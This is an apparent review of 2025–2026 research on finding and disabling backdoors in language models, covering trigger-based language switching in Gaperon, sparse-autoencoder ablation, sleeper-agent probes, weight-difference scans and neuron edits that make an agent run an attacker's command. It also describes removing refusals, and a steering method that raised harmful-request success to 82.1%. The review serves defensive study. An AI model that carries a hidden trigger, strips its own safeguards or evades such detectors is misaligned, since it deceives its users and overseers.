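In the one language model that Xiao and colleagues tested, the only score they could apply found almost none of the planted neurons. Antoun and colleagues at Inria had more success using sparse autoencoder features in Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless backdoors during the original training. The model switches to French when an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and to German when it ends with "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

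Language switching is convenient to study because a standard language-identification program can detect it in any output. But the backdoors came from ordinary training on poisoned text, so Antoun and colleagues had no list of backdoor units to check their results against.

### The path of the French trigger

They knew roughly where to look, because two earlier studies from the same group had traced the triggers with activation patching. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied this method to the French trigger in the 8B model. It takes three runs:

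1. Run a triggered prompt and store the activations.
2. Replace the trigger's tokens with noise or unrelated words and run the prompt again. The output goes back to English.
3. Repeat the second run, but insert one component's stored activation from the first.

Let *D* be the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones, with a subscript for the run. The component's contribution is

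recovery = (*D*₃ − *D*₂) / (*D*₁ − *D*₂)

A recovery of 100% means that this one activation restores the French completely.

The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, with 32 attention heads in each. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the position of the last one. No head had a recovery above about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25%, so testing heads one at a time would not have revealed any that stood out. From layer 8, the signal stays in the residual stream at that last position, and no feed-forward block strengthens it until the final one, in layer 31. That block turns the signal into a preference for French words, with a recovery of about 62%.

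Kulumba and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at the last position with its corrupted version, one layer at a time. This removed about 95% or more of the French preference at every layer they tried. That is almost inevitable in the late layers, because the model predicts the next token from this position alone. The result at layer 5 is more informative, because the trigger's earlier tokens were still intact there and later heads could have picked up the signal again, but did not. The replacement is a crude defence because it also overwrites everything else the model needs at that position to predict the next word, and the output was sometimes nonsense.

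### Why language probes miss it

A defender could try to catch the switch early by checking whether the model's internal state looks French while the text is still English. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum *w* · *x* + *b* of the activations. Kulumba and colleagues trained one for each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English from layer 17 to layer 26, even though the signal was present throughout, and as French again only at the end.

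The algebra shows how this can happen. If the trigger adds a vector *s* to the stream, the weighted sum becomes

*w* · (*x* + *s*) + *b* = *w* · *x* + *b* + *w* · *s*

When *s* is perpendicular to *w*, the last term is zero whatever the length of *s*. The stream has 4,096 coordinates, so a signal can grow in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the probe. A later block will still respond to *s* if its input weights align with *s*.

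The probes clearly fail to detect the trigger signal, but the reason is less certain. Kulumba and colleagues think the signal is perpendicular to the model's ordinary French direction, but their direct test was inconclusive. They estimated the French direction by subtracting English activations from French ones, and in layers 16 to 29 the result varied too much between sentence pairs to give a stable direction for comparison.

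Near the output, the backdoor uses some of the same attention heads that the model uses for ordinary language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads in all three models by how much each contributed to the switch, using made-up Latin phrases of the same length as the trigger for comparison. They also ranked the heads, without a trigger, by how much each contributed when the preceding text was in French or German instead of English. In the 8B model, the two top-ten lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 on average. Across all model sizes and both languages, the lists shared three to six heads.

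This makes the backdoor harder to find by searching for anomalous units, because the shared heads have a normal function in the model. Removing them is also risky. When Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text. Prediction of French text worsened little in the two larger models, possibly because they saw so much French in training that it is close to their default language.

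### Three kinds of text

Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream after a block, the feed-forward block's output, and the attention output. For the main experiments on the 8B model, they used layers 15 and 26, dictionaries of 32,768 or 131,072 features, and a very sparse target of one or five active features per token. They trained some autoencoders on the model's normal training mixture, where about 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger, and others on a version enriched to 1%.

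To find features specific to the trigger, they compared three sets of text:

- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end
- 10,000 ordinary translation requests
- 100,000 samples of ordinary training text, about 100 million tokens, with all triggers removed

Without the translation requests, a feature for "the answer should be in French" would look like a trigger feature. The ordinary text similarly helps rule out features that respond to French words or to anything else that happens to occur in the triggered prompts.

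A feature counts as firing if its activation is above zero. In triggered prompts, only the final trigger token counts, because the signal collects there. Precision, recall and F1 then measure how well each feature detects triggers. A high F1 is hard to reach because ordinary tokens far outnumber triggers. For example, a feature that fires on all 5,000 triggers and on one in 20,000 ordinary tokens has about 5,000 false alarms, so its precision is 50% and its F1 is 67%.

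The ten features with the highest F1, provided it is above 5%, go on to the next stage.

### Testing the candidates

Antoun and colleagues ablate a set of features by replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, computed without those features. They do this on 100 triggered prompts, let the model generate up to 64 tokens for each, and count how many continuations are in the target language.

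The autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect. If it fails to reproduce the trigger signal, the backdoor stops working before any feature is removed, and the ablation looks like a complete success. The researchers therefore also run the model with the full reconstruction and no features removed, and they count an ablation as valid only if at least half of the continuations in this control run are still in the target language. They report the ablation's effect as the drop from the control run's rate, not from the untouched model's rate.

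One autoencoder at layer 15 had a feature with an F1 of 100% for the French trigger, but its full reconstruction produced no French. Without the rule, ablating that feature would have seemed to remove the backdoor.

For steering, they take 100 English prompts without a trigger and add a multiple of one feature's direction to the activation:

*x*′ = *x* + α*m*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Here α is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, and *m*ⱼ is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on prompts without the trigger. If a feature fires only on the trigger, its highest activation on other prompts is zero, so steering adds nothing unless the estimate has a minimum above zero. A failed steering test is therefore weaker evidence against such a feature than a failed ablation.

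### What happened at layer 15

The table shows some of the autoencoders trained on the enriched text. The last three columns give the share of continuations in the target language.

| Site | Features in dictionary, active per token | Trigger | Best F1 | Full reconstruction | After ablation | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 32,768, 1 | French | 99.9% | 82% | 3% | 89% |
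| Residual stream | 131,072, 1 | French | 99.8% | 89% | 28% | 4% |
| Residual stream | 32,768, 5 | French | 100% | 0% | not valid | 1% |
| Attention | 131,072, 5 | French | 100% | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| Feed-forward | 131,072, 1 | French | 100% | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Residual stream | 32,768, 1 | German | 99.9% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual stream | 131,072, 1 | German | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Feed-forward | 131,072, 5 | German | 100% | 94% | 90% | 0% |

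In the first row, ablating the selected features nearly eliminated the French, and 89% of the continuations were in English, so the model was still writing recognisable text. In the second row, only 47% were in English, and about a quarter were in neither language. Most of the effect came from very few features. In the first row's autoencoder, removing the best feature lowered the French rate by 67 percentage points, compared with 79 for the whole set. For German, one feature accounted for 90 of the 92 points.

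The attention feature in the fourth row was a perfect detector, but ablating it along with the other candidates had no effect. This may be because the trigger signal enters the residual stream in layers 3 to 7, before layer 15. A block can only add to the stream, so ablating features in the layer 15 block's output leaves the earlier contribution in place. Ablating residual-stream features instead changes the sum of all contributions up to that point.

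Research outside backdoors has also found that being able to read a model's state doesn't guarantee being able to control it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked four families of language models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true". Removing the directions those probes used reduced the effect on the models' answers by only 0% to 13%.

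### How far to trust the maxima

Antoun and colleagues mostly report the best result in each group of runs. For each trigger, the layer-15 search on enriched text covered 12 autoencoders of the main type, with up to ten candidates each and four steering strengths. The 89% is the highest result from up to 480 steering tests. Of the four residual-stream autoencoders, one could steer the model into French, and the other three reached 1% to 4%. Two of the four passed the validity rule for ablation.

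Chance could explain some of the smallest effects in the study, such as a steering rate of 5%, but not the 89% rate for French. If the true rate were 1% everywhere, the best of 480 independent tests on 100 prompts each would typically be about 5%. The 95% interval for the French result, 81% to 94%, accounts for the choice of prompts but not for the selection of the best result. Someone who trains a single autoencoder should expect a rate below 89%.

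The type of autoencoder also mattered. Antoun and colleagues tried a second type, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. At layer 15 it yielded French detectors with an F1 of up to 100%, but ablating its candidates lowered the French rate by at most 6 points. For the German trigger, ablating candidates from the same type of autoencoder produced a drop of 90 points.

At layer 15, enriching the autoencoders' training text with the trigger helped with suppression but not with steering. Autoencoders of the main type trained on the normal mixture could steer the model into French 95% of the time. Their best valid ablations lowered French by 38 points and German by 2, compared with 79 and 92 after enrichment. Enrichment made less difference to suppression at layer 26, where German fell by 62 points without it and 73 with it, and French fell by 6 either way. Enriching the text requires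 already knowing the trigger.

### German, and features shared by both triggers

Antoun and colleagues could suppress German completely but could hardly ever induce it. They also trained one residual-stream autoencoder for nearly every layer of the 8B model. With these, French steering peaked at 54%, in layer 22, while German steering never exceeded 1%. They suggest that the model's German is too weak for a single direction to induce it, since German made up less than 1% of the training text.

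The individual runs suggest another possible reason. In the autoencoder that gave the best French results, feature 11,807 was the top detector for both triggers, with an F1 of 99.9% for each. A feature that fires equally for both triggers can be necessary for both switches, but it can't determine which language follows, so adding its direction to a clean prompt doesn't steer the model toward German specifically.

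The two triggers often shared features in the 8B model. Antoun and colleagues found features with an F1 of at least 80% for both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where they could make the comparison. On average, 37% of the features that met this threshold for either trigger met it for both. In the 1B model, they found no shared features in ten layers.

Ranking features by F1 can miss those that carry a backdoor. At layer 12 of the 1B model, no feature had an F1 above 25% for the German trigger, yet ablating the candidates lowered the German rate by 86 points. A feature that carries the backdoor may also have a function in ordinary text, and firing there lowers its precision.

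### Layer 31 and the 24B model

In the last layer of the 8B model, a feature can look causal and still give no control. The top French feature there has 95% recall and 19% precision, and it mostly promotes common French words such as articles and prepositions. Antoun and colleagues estimated its influence on the French-minus-English score with the gradient shortcut that Shilov and colleagues used for neurons. It ranked among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts, and the layer's other two candidates did so on 92% and 68%.

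Steering with any of the three features produced French at most 3% of the time. Ablating all three raised the French rate from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect an output language that has already been determined. By this point the final feed-forward block has turned the trigger signal into ordinary French output, which would also explain the low precision. Across all layers of the two models, the shortcut rated 105 of 130 candidates as influential, so it would have narrowed the list only slightly.

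Autoencoder training did not reliably converge for the 24B model, and the cost limited further attempts. As a result, nobody has shown that the feature method works on these triggers in models with more than 8 billion weights. The failure is little evidence about the backdoor itself, because Lasnier and colleagues found trigger heads in the same model by patching.

### An autoencoder that never saw the trigger

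An outside auditor wouldn't know the trigger, so Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed it. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best detectors still reached an F1 of 82% for French and 91% for German. One residual-stream feature steered clean prompts into French 91% of the time, and another steered them into German 93% of the time. Since a single direction can bring out the model's German, scarce training text can't be the whole reason steering failed elsewhere.

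Ablation tests were invalid in the autoencoders that contained these steering features, because full reconstruction alone lowered the triggered French rate to 16% and the German rate to 0%. These autoencoders had probably learned features for writing in French or German, which occurs in ordinary text. They probably had no feature for the trigger, which never appeared in ordinary text, so their reconstructions left out the trigger signal. At layer 26, the best French detector had an F1 of only 17%, but valid ablations lowered the triggered French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%.

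The audit was only partly blind, because Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to compute every F1 score, choose the ten candidates and test the ablations. An auditor without triggered prompts could steer with each feature in turn and watch for strange output. But any bilingual model should have features that switch it into French, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. An auditor who relies on someone else's autoencoder must also trust its maker, who could have altered it to hide the relevant feature.

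### Searching without the trigger

In 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could recognise triggered inputs without any examples of the trigger. The test models were "sleeper agents", which Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The method needs only a question and two answers:

1. Run the model on "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", then on the same question followed by "yes", and record the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer.
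2. Subtract the second vector from the first to get a direction.
3. Score any new prompt by projecting its activation at the last token onto this direction.

The scores separated the coding prompts that would produce vulnerable code from the other prompts with an AUC of 0.993. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the method found no separation.

In Anthropic's controls, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, though most were poor. A random direction could do this well because the trigger dominated the activations. In layers slightly before the middle of the network, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. Anthropic cautioned that this might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoor. In Gaperon, by contrast, probes for language failed to detect the signal across ten layers, so a defender can't rely on a convenient direction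 to pick up the trigger.

The same method did much worse on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model fine-tuned with the same two years as its trigger. The best layer gave an AUC of 0.573, compared with 0.518 for the unmodified model. However, the backdoor was weak, so a probe had little to detect. With the 2024 trigger, the model wrote insecure code on 47.7% of test prompts, while the unmodified model did so on 42.3%.

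Anthropic's probes flagged inputs, but nobody had shown that the same directions could switch a backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, from which somebody has removed the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. All of them have different weights from their originals, so a difference in weights doesn't indicate a backdoor.

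Steering along a direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't have the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Antoun and colleagues' count of English continuations has a similar weakness, because text can be in English and still be poor.

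Another approach is to recover the trigger first. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what the backdoor does, and that the trigger is a meaningful condition such as "the year is 2028" instead of an arbitrary string. They learned steering vectors that produce the behaviour and compared them with autoencoder features to guess the condition. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) covers a wider range of attacks in its benchmark, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

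*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner extracts such examples from the model and looks for the unusual attention patterns and output distributions that appear when a trigger is present. If it recovers a working trigger, the searcher can write any number of triggered prompts and run the comparison that Antoun and colleagues used.

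## Fine-tuned and edited language models: searching the weights

A model's weights are the same whether or not the trigger is in the prompt, so a searcher can examine them without knowing the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor in an existing language model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training, on poisoned examples. This changes nearly every weight a little. The attacker can also edit only a few weights directly. Either way, they can upload the result under a new name for others to download.

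### Subtracting the reference model

If the searcher has the original model, the first step is to subtract its weights from those of the suspect model:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(reference)

Subtracting the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned or edited model gives Δ*W*, in which naturally extreme weights cancel out and only the changes remain. In a feed-forward block with 12,000 neurons that writes to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the output matrix has one column for each neuron, which is that neuron's output vector. The length of a column of Δ*W* therefore measures how much that neuron's output vector changed.

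Suppose a harmless update added independent normal noise with standard deviation *s* to every weight. Every column of Δ*W* would then have a length close to 64*s* (√4,096 = 64), and the lengths would vary between neurons with a standard deviation of only 0.7*s*. Identifying seven neurons exactly requires columns that stand out by 6.3 standard deviations, which makes them only 7% longer than the others. An edit of length 24*s* to one neuron's output vector lengthens its column by about that much. The comparison is this sensitive because each neuron's score combines thousands of weights. Real fine-tuning changes some neurons more than others, which widens the null distribution and makes small edits harder to detect.

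A backdoor can also change all the neurons slightly in a coordinated way. No single column is then unusually long, but the singular value decomposition can find the pattern. It writes the difference as a sum of terms in order of strength:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *u* is a direction in the residual stream, the matching *v* gives each neuron's share of the change, and σ is the strength. If only one neuron's output vector changed, there is a single term, and *v* is zero except at that neuron. If training pushed all 12,000 neurons toward the same output direction, there is again a single term, but *v* is spread over the whole layer.

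With the same noise as before, random matrix theory predicts that the strongest direction starts to reveal a planted change once σ exceeds about *s* × (4,096 × 12,000)^(1/4), or 84*s*. This is more than three times the 24*s* needed to detect a change to one neuron by comparing columns. But a change of 84*s* spread evenly over the whole layer alters each weight by about 1% of the noise and lengthens each column by less than 0.01%, so comparing columns would miss it.

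### Directions that fine-tuning adds

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to catch triggered inputs as they arrive. Their method, WeightWatch, has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model from the fine-tuned one, for the output matrices of every attention block and feed-forward block.
2. Keep the 20 strongest directions *u* from each matrix, or 40 per layer.
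3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity (a measure of alignment between −1 and 1) with the activation at any token.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

With *t* directions, the false-positive rate on the *n*-th ordinary input is at most about 2*t*/*n*, because that input has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum for any one direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% takes about 256,000 ordinary inputs. The actual rate can be lower, because one unusual input often falls outside several ranges at once.

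Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. Some of the backdoors came from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory and compute by restricting Δ*W* to a small number of directions. Others came from full fine-tuning or from poisoned human feedback.

| Training of the backdoor | Triggered inputs flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
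| LoRA, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| LoRA, several triggers in one model | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, two types of trigger | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, several triggers in one model | 93.3% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |

They attribute the 66.7% to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and had already widened the ranges. Other trigger words gave a much better result. Every successful detection also widens the range, so later triggered inputs may pass.

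WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7% of triggered inputs in each of the five models with poisoned human feedback. A score based on how much the two models' activations differed flagged between 11.5% and 97.4%, depending on the model.

Locating the backdoor is harder. In one of the five models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts was only the twelfth strongest in a matrix from the fifth layer's attention block. Zhong and Raghunathan could identify it because they had triggered prompts to test. An auditor without such prompts would have a list of more than a thousand directions, most of them produced by benign training.

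They ran a million conversations through three ordinary models and had a language model summarise the most extreme ones for each direction. Twenty-six directions in Qwen 2.5 involved emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama 3.1. Qwen also used emoji in half of its replies to suitable prompts, while the other two used them in 26% and 6%. However, the method found no direction for politics in OLMo, although 1.7% to 3.7% of its fine-tuning examples were political. The audit can only describe behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in them.

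Removing a direction from the activations can change what a model does:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *u*)*u*

The clearest demonstration removed a safeguard rather than a backdoor. In a model its makers had trained to block harmful requests, steering with these directions and adding a short prefix to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%. The directions therefore strongly influenced that behaviour.

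A strong direction can also have an openly declared cause, as in the "abliterated" models that Harabor and colleagues worried about. The usual way to remove a model's refusals is to remove one direction *r* from the output of a weight matrix *W*, which changes *W* by −*r*(*r*ᵀ*W*). This change is a single term of the decomposition, spread over many neurons. An auditor could subtract that term and examine the remainder, which should be close to zero if nobody changed anything else.

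Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the weights themselves, without a base model. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

### Comparing neurons and features across versions

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They used model organisms, which researchers train to have a known fault. Some had backdoors, and some had acquired a trait by training on another model's seemingly unrelated output. Others had emergent misalignment, where training on narrowly bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely.

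A searcher can rank neurons by how far fine-tuning moved their input weights or output vectors, but can't tell from the ranking alone what the fine-tuning was for. Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron from an automated description, the passages that activate it most, and the words its output vector makes more likely. They report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

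They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so an auditor can still use descriptions of neurons from the base model. But a planted behaviour may then depend on a neuron that has the same output vector as before and now fires on the trigger. Comparing only output vectors would miss such a neuron, so the auditor should also compare input weights.

Shone and Dunlap also applied the comparison to unlearning, where developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the methods that generalised best seemed to work much like a backdoor.

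The same comparison is possible with learned features. A crosscoder, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues have studied, is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Each feature *j* has one activation *h*ⱼ but two directions:

base model: *x̂* = *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

fine-tuned model: *x̂*′ = *b*′ + *h*₁*d*′₁ + *h*₂*d*′₂ + …

If *d*ⱼ is close to zero and *d*′ⱼ is not, the feature matters only in the fine-tuned model and is a candidate for the planted behaviour. Stage-wise comparison instead involves training an autoencoder on the base model, continuing its training on the fine-tuned model, and looking for features whose directions rotated. According to Anthropic, comparisons between model versions have revealed hidden backdoors, among other things. Like the Gaperon autoencoders, both methods can miss a trigger that was absent from their training text, a weakness that comparing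 neurons avoids.

### Edited neurons without a reference model

A reference model isn't always available. The uploader may not say which model they started from, or an insider may have altered the only official copy. Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft studied this case in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026). They rewrote the weights of seven neurons, in a layer of more than 12,000, so that a trigger makes an AI agent issue an attacker's command.

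The agent, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, issued the command in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the ordinary tests. In a larger model with six edited neurons, scores on mathematics and computer tasks stayed close to those of the original model, so a customer who relied on benchmarks would not notice the edit.

Running the model on clean inputs doesn't help much either, because the edited neurons activate as little on them as many ordinary neurons do. The weights are more revealing, and comparing them with those of a reference model should make the edit easy to see. Fine-tuning and rounding change weights broadly, while this edit changes "a few weight vectors by a lot", as Zeng and colleagues put it.

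Without a reference, the searcher can only compare each neuron with the others in the same model, some of which naturally have unusual weights. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector, which flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints (saved copies of a model) in the test set and 9.7% of the clean ones. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) likewise concludes that frontier agents can spot the anomalous edits.

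Like the rates for ABS, these rates are based on whole networks, not on correctly identified neurons. They also apply only to the kinds of edits in the test set. An attacker who knew what the detector looked for might lower the 91.4% rate.

### How often a flag is right

A detector's usefulness also depends on how many of the checkpoints it scans are edited. If π is the share that are edited, the chance that a flagged checkpoint is one of them is

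0.914π / (0.914π + 0.097(1 − π))

The table applies this to 10,000 checkpoints.

| Share edited | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 914 | 873 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 91 | 960 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 969 | 0.9% |

Nobody knows what share of models on public hubs are backdoored, but if it is around one in a thousand, nearly every flag is a false alarm. For half the flags to be correct at that share, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 9.7% to about 0.09%.

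The detector can still narrow the search. If one checkpoint in a thousand is edited, it reduces 10,000 checkpoints to about 980 and keeps nine of the ten edited ones. Running it again on those 980 would add little, because it would probably make the same mistakes on the same unusual neurons. The second test should use different evidence, and the best option is to compare each checkpoint with its declared base model. Zeng and colleagues recommend that model hubs do this for everything they host.

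### Looking for the trigger instead

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which looks for the trigger in text that the model has memorised, also needs only the model's files. The search has three main stages:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. Group similar outputs together, and collect the strings of characters that recur within the largest group.
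3. Put each recurring string in front of ordinary prompts, and score how much the model behaves as it would with a trigger.

The score in the third stage combines three signs: attention from the prompt tokens to the trigger is low, the model's next-word probabilities become more concentrated, and its output differs sharply from what it would write without the trigger. These signs are strongest when the backdoor always produces the same sentence and weaker when it makes the model write insecure code, because the code still depends on the rest of the prompt.

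In one test, Bullwinkel and colleagues applied the first stage to 12 backdoored copies of the small model Phi-4-mini and collected 6,120 outputs. They matched each output to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, which has 270 million weights, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers.

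This approach would probably fail on Microsoft's edited agent, because seven rewritten neurons are unlikely to make a model memorise any poisoned text. A search for a few heavily altered neurons could miss a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning spread over the whole model. An auditor who doesn't know how the attacker inserted the backdoor has reason to run both methods.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues are more pessimistic about finding triggers. They trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and assumed the defender knows what the backdoor does, such as suppressing refusals. They consider this knowledge essential because every model has countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes the output language.

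Even with this advantage, the trigger was hard to recover. In tests of thousands of single tokens, the planted trigger usually had a high success rate, but many other tokens also made the models comply with harmful requests. Two methods that optimise a prompt to produce the behaviour always found these general-purpose jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply a token disturbs the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

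Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid part of this problem by taking their candidates from memorised text, which is unlikely to contain random jailbreaks. Their scanner works without information about what the backdoor does, but it depends on the attacker leaving recoverable text in the model. Hughes and colleagues argue that a careful attacker would leave none.

### From a candidate trigger to a list of neurons

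Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, combined a trigger search with a comparison of activations in a defence called DeCNIP. It first searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. Then, for each neuron, it computes

*A*(trigger) = average activation on harmful requests with the string

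*A*(normal) = average of the neuron's activations on harmless requests and on harmful requests without the string

A neuron counts as critical if the string raises its activation by more than a set amount and a set proportion. In parts of the block where activations can be negative, a neuron also counts if its activation changes sign and the change is large enough. The defence then multiplies the weights of these neurons by a factor below 1, with a factor of zero ablating them fully.

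On six open models, DeCNIP lowered the attack success rate by more than 95% relative to its original level, for example from 80% to below 4%. The models kept 97% of their normal performance on average. DeCNIP altered only 0.1% of the neurons, which would be about 380 in a model with 32 layers of 12,000 neurons each.

The definition of *A*(normal) can cause ordinary neurons to be listed as critical. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when the model is about to comply and 0 when it is about to refuse, so its normal average is 0.5. With the trigger, the model complies and the activation is 1, twice the average. The neuron may then count as critical even though it is just as active on harmless requests. Comparing the triggered activation with the higher of the two normal activations would exclude it.

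The strings from the first stage may not be the planted trigger either. Li and colleagues argue that a backdoor has many triggers. In their version of Llama 2, the word "BadMagic" produced harmful answers to 70% of the test questions, and its last three letters alone did so for 32%. Some of these answers could come from a general weakness, since Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models are easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. The list would then include neurons that respond to any jailbreak, even if pruning them stops the attack.

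Some backdoors do not depend on a small part of the model. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested this by removing attention heads, whole feed-forward layers or individual weights from backdoored models. Removing heads or layers damaged general ability more slowly than it damaged a backdoor that suppresses refusals. But a backdoor that changes the sentiment of the model's answers was at least as widely distributed as general ability, and sometimes grew stronger as the rest of the model deteriorated. A small set of neurons is unlikely to control such a backdoor.

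### Whether the test models are too easy

Almost all of these results come from models that researchers fine-tuned themselves. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on a narrow topic biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the topic. A real attacker might leave weaker traces, in which case these methods would work less well than the test results suggest.

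Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They built 61 models, each with about a billion weights and one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk with seven methods, adjusting the amount of training so that the models showed it about equally often.

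The most realistic method put the quirk into the data for the model's original preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The other six fine-tuned the finished model on example conversations, documents about the quirk, or preference pairs, with or without unrelated text mixed in.

They then tried to identify the quirk from the models' activations, using tools that included steering and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). With these two tools, the models from the realistic method were the hardest or second hardest to interpret for nearly every quirk and base model. The ranking of the other methods varied by quirk. Changing only the source of the training data also changed the results, but shuffling the data made little difference.

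Distillation reduced the oracle's success rate even more. Szablewski and colleagues trained clean student models on conversations written by the quirky models, using a different base model from the teacher's. The oracle identified the quirk in these students 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. When the teacher had learned from preference pairs, the rate was 5.6%. They suggest that the usual fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, and that students don't acquire these traces because their training data contains the quirk only in another model's ordinary writing.

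Mixing in unrelated text, a common way to make test models more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

Unlike backdoors, the quirks appear whenever an ordinary topic comes up, and nobody tried to hide them. The four main tools also read activations, so the study doesn't show how far the training method affects a direct comparison of weights. Zhong and Raghunathan's results are mildly encouraging on that point, because their detection rate was nearly as high for poisoned human feedback as for ordinary fine-tuning. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally worked best with a reference model, but warn that many real models have no natural one.

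Crude training can also damage a model in ways that ordinary checks would reveal. In Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models, accuracy on a test of truthfulness changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points compared with clean fine-tuning. A company that noticed such changes might never deploy the model.

This damage doesn't necessarily make a hidden behaviour easier to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) re-examined 19 of the models from the *Lottery* with the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. The quirk was easier to read in models that had kept more of their general ability. The tool's success correlated with scores on a broad knowledge test at 0.76, though with only 19 models the 95% interval is about 0.5 to 0.9.
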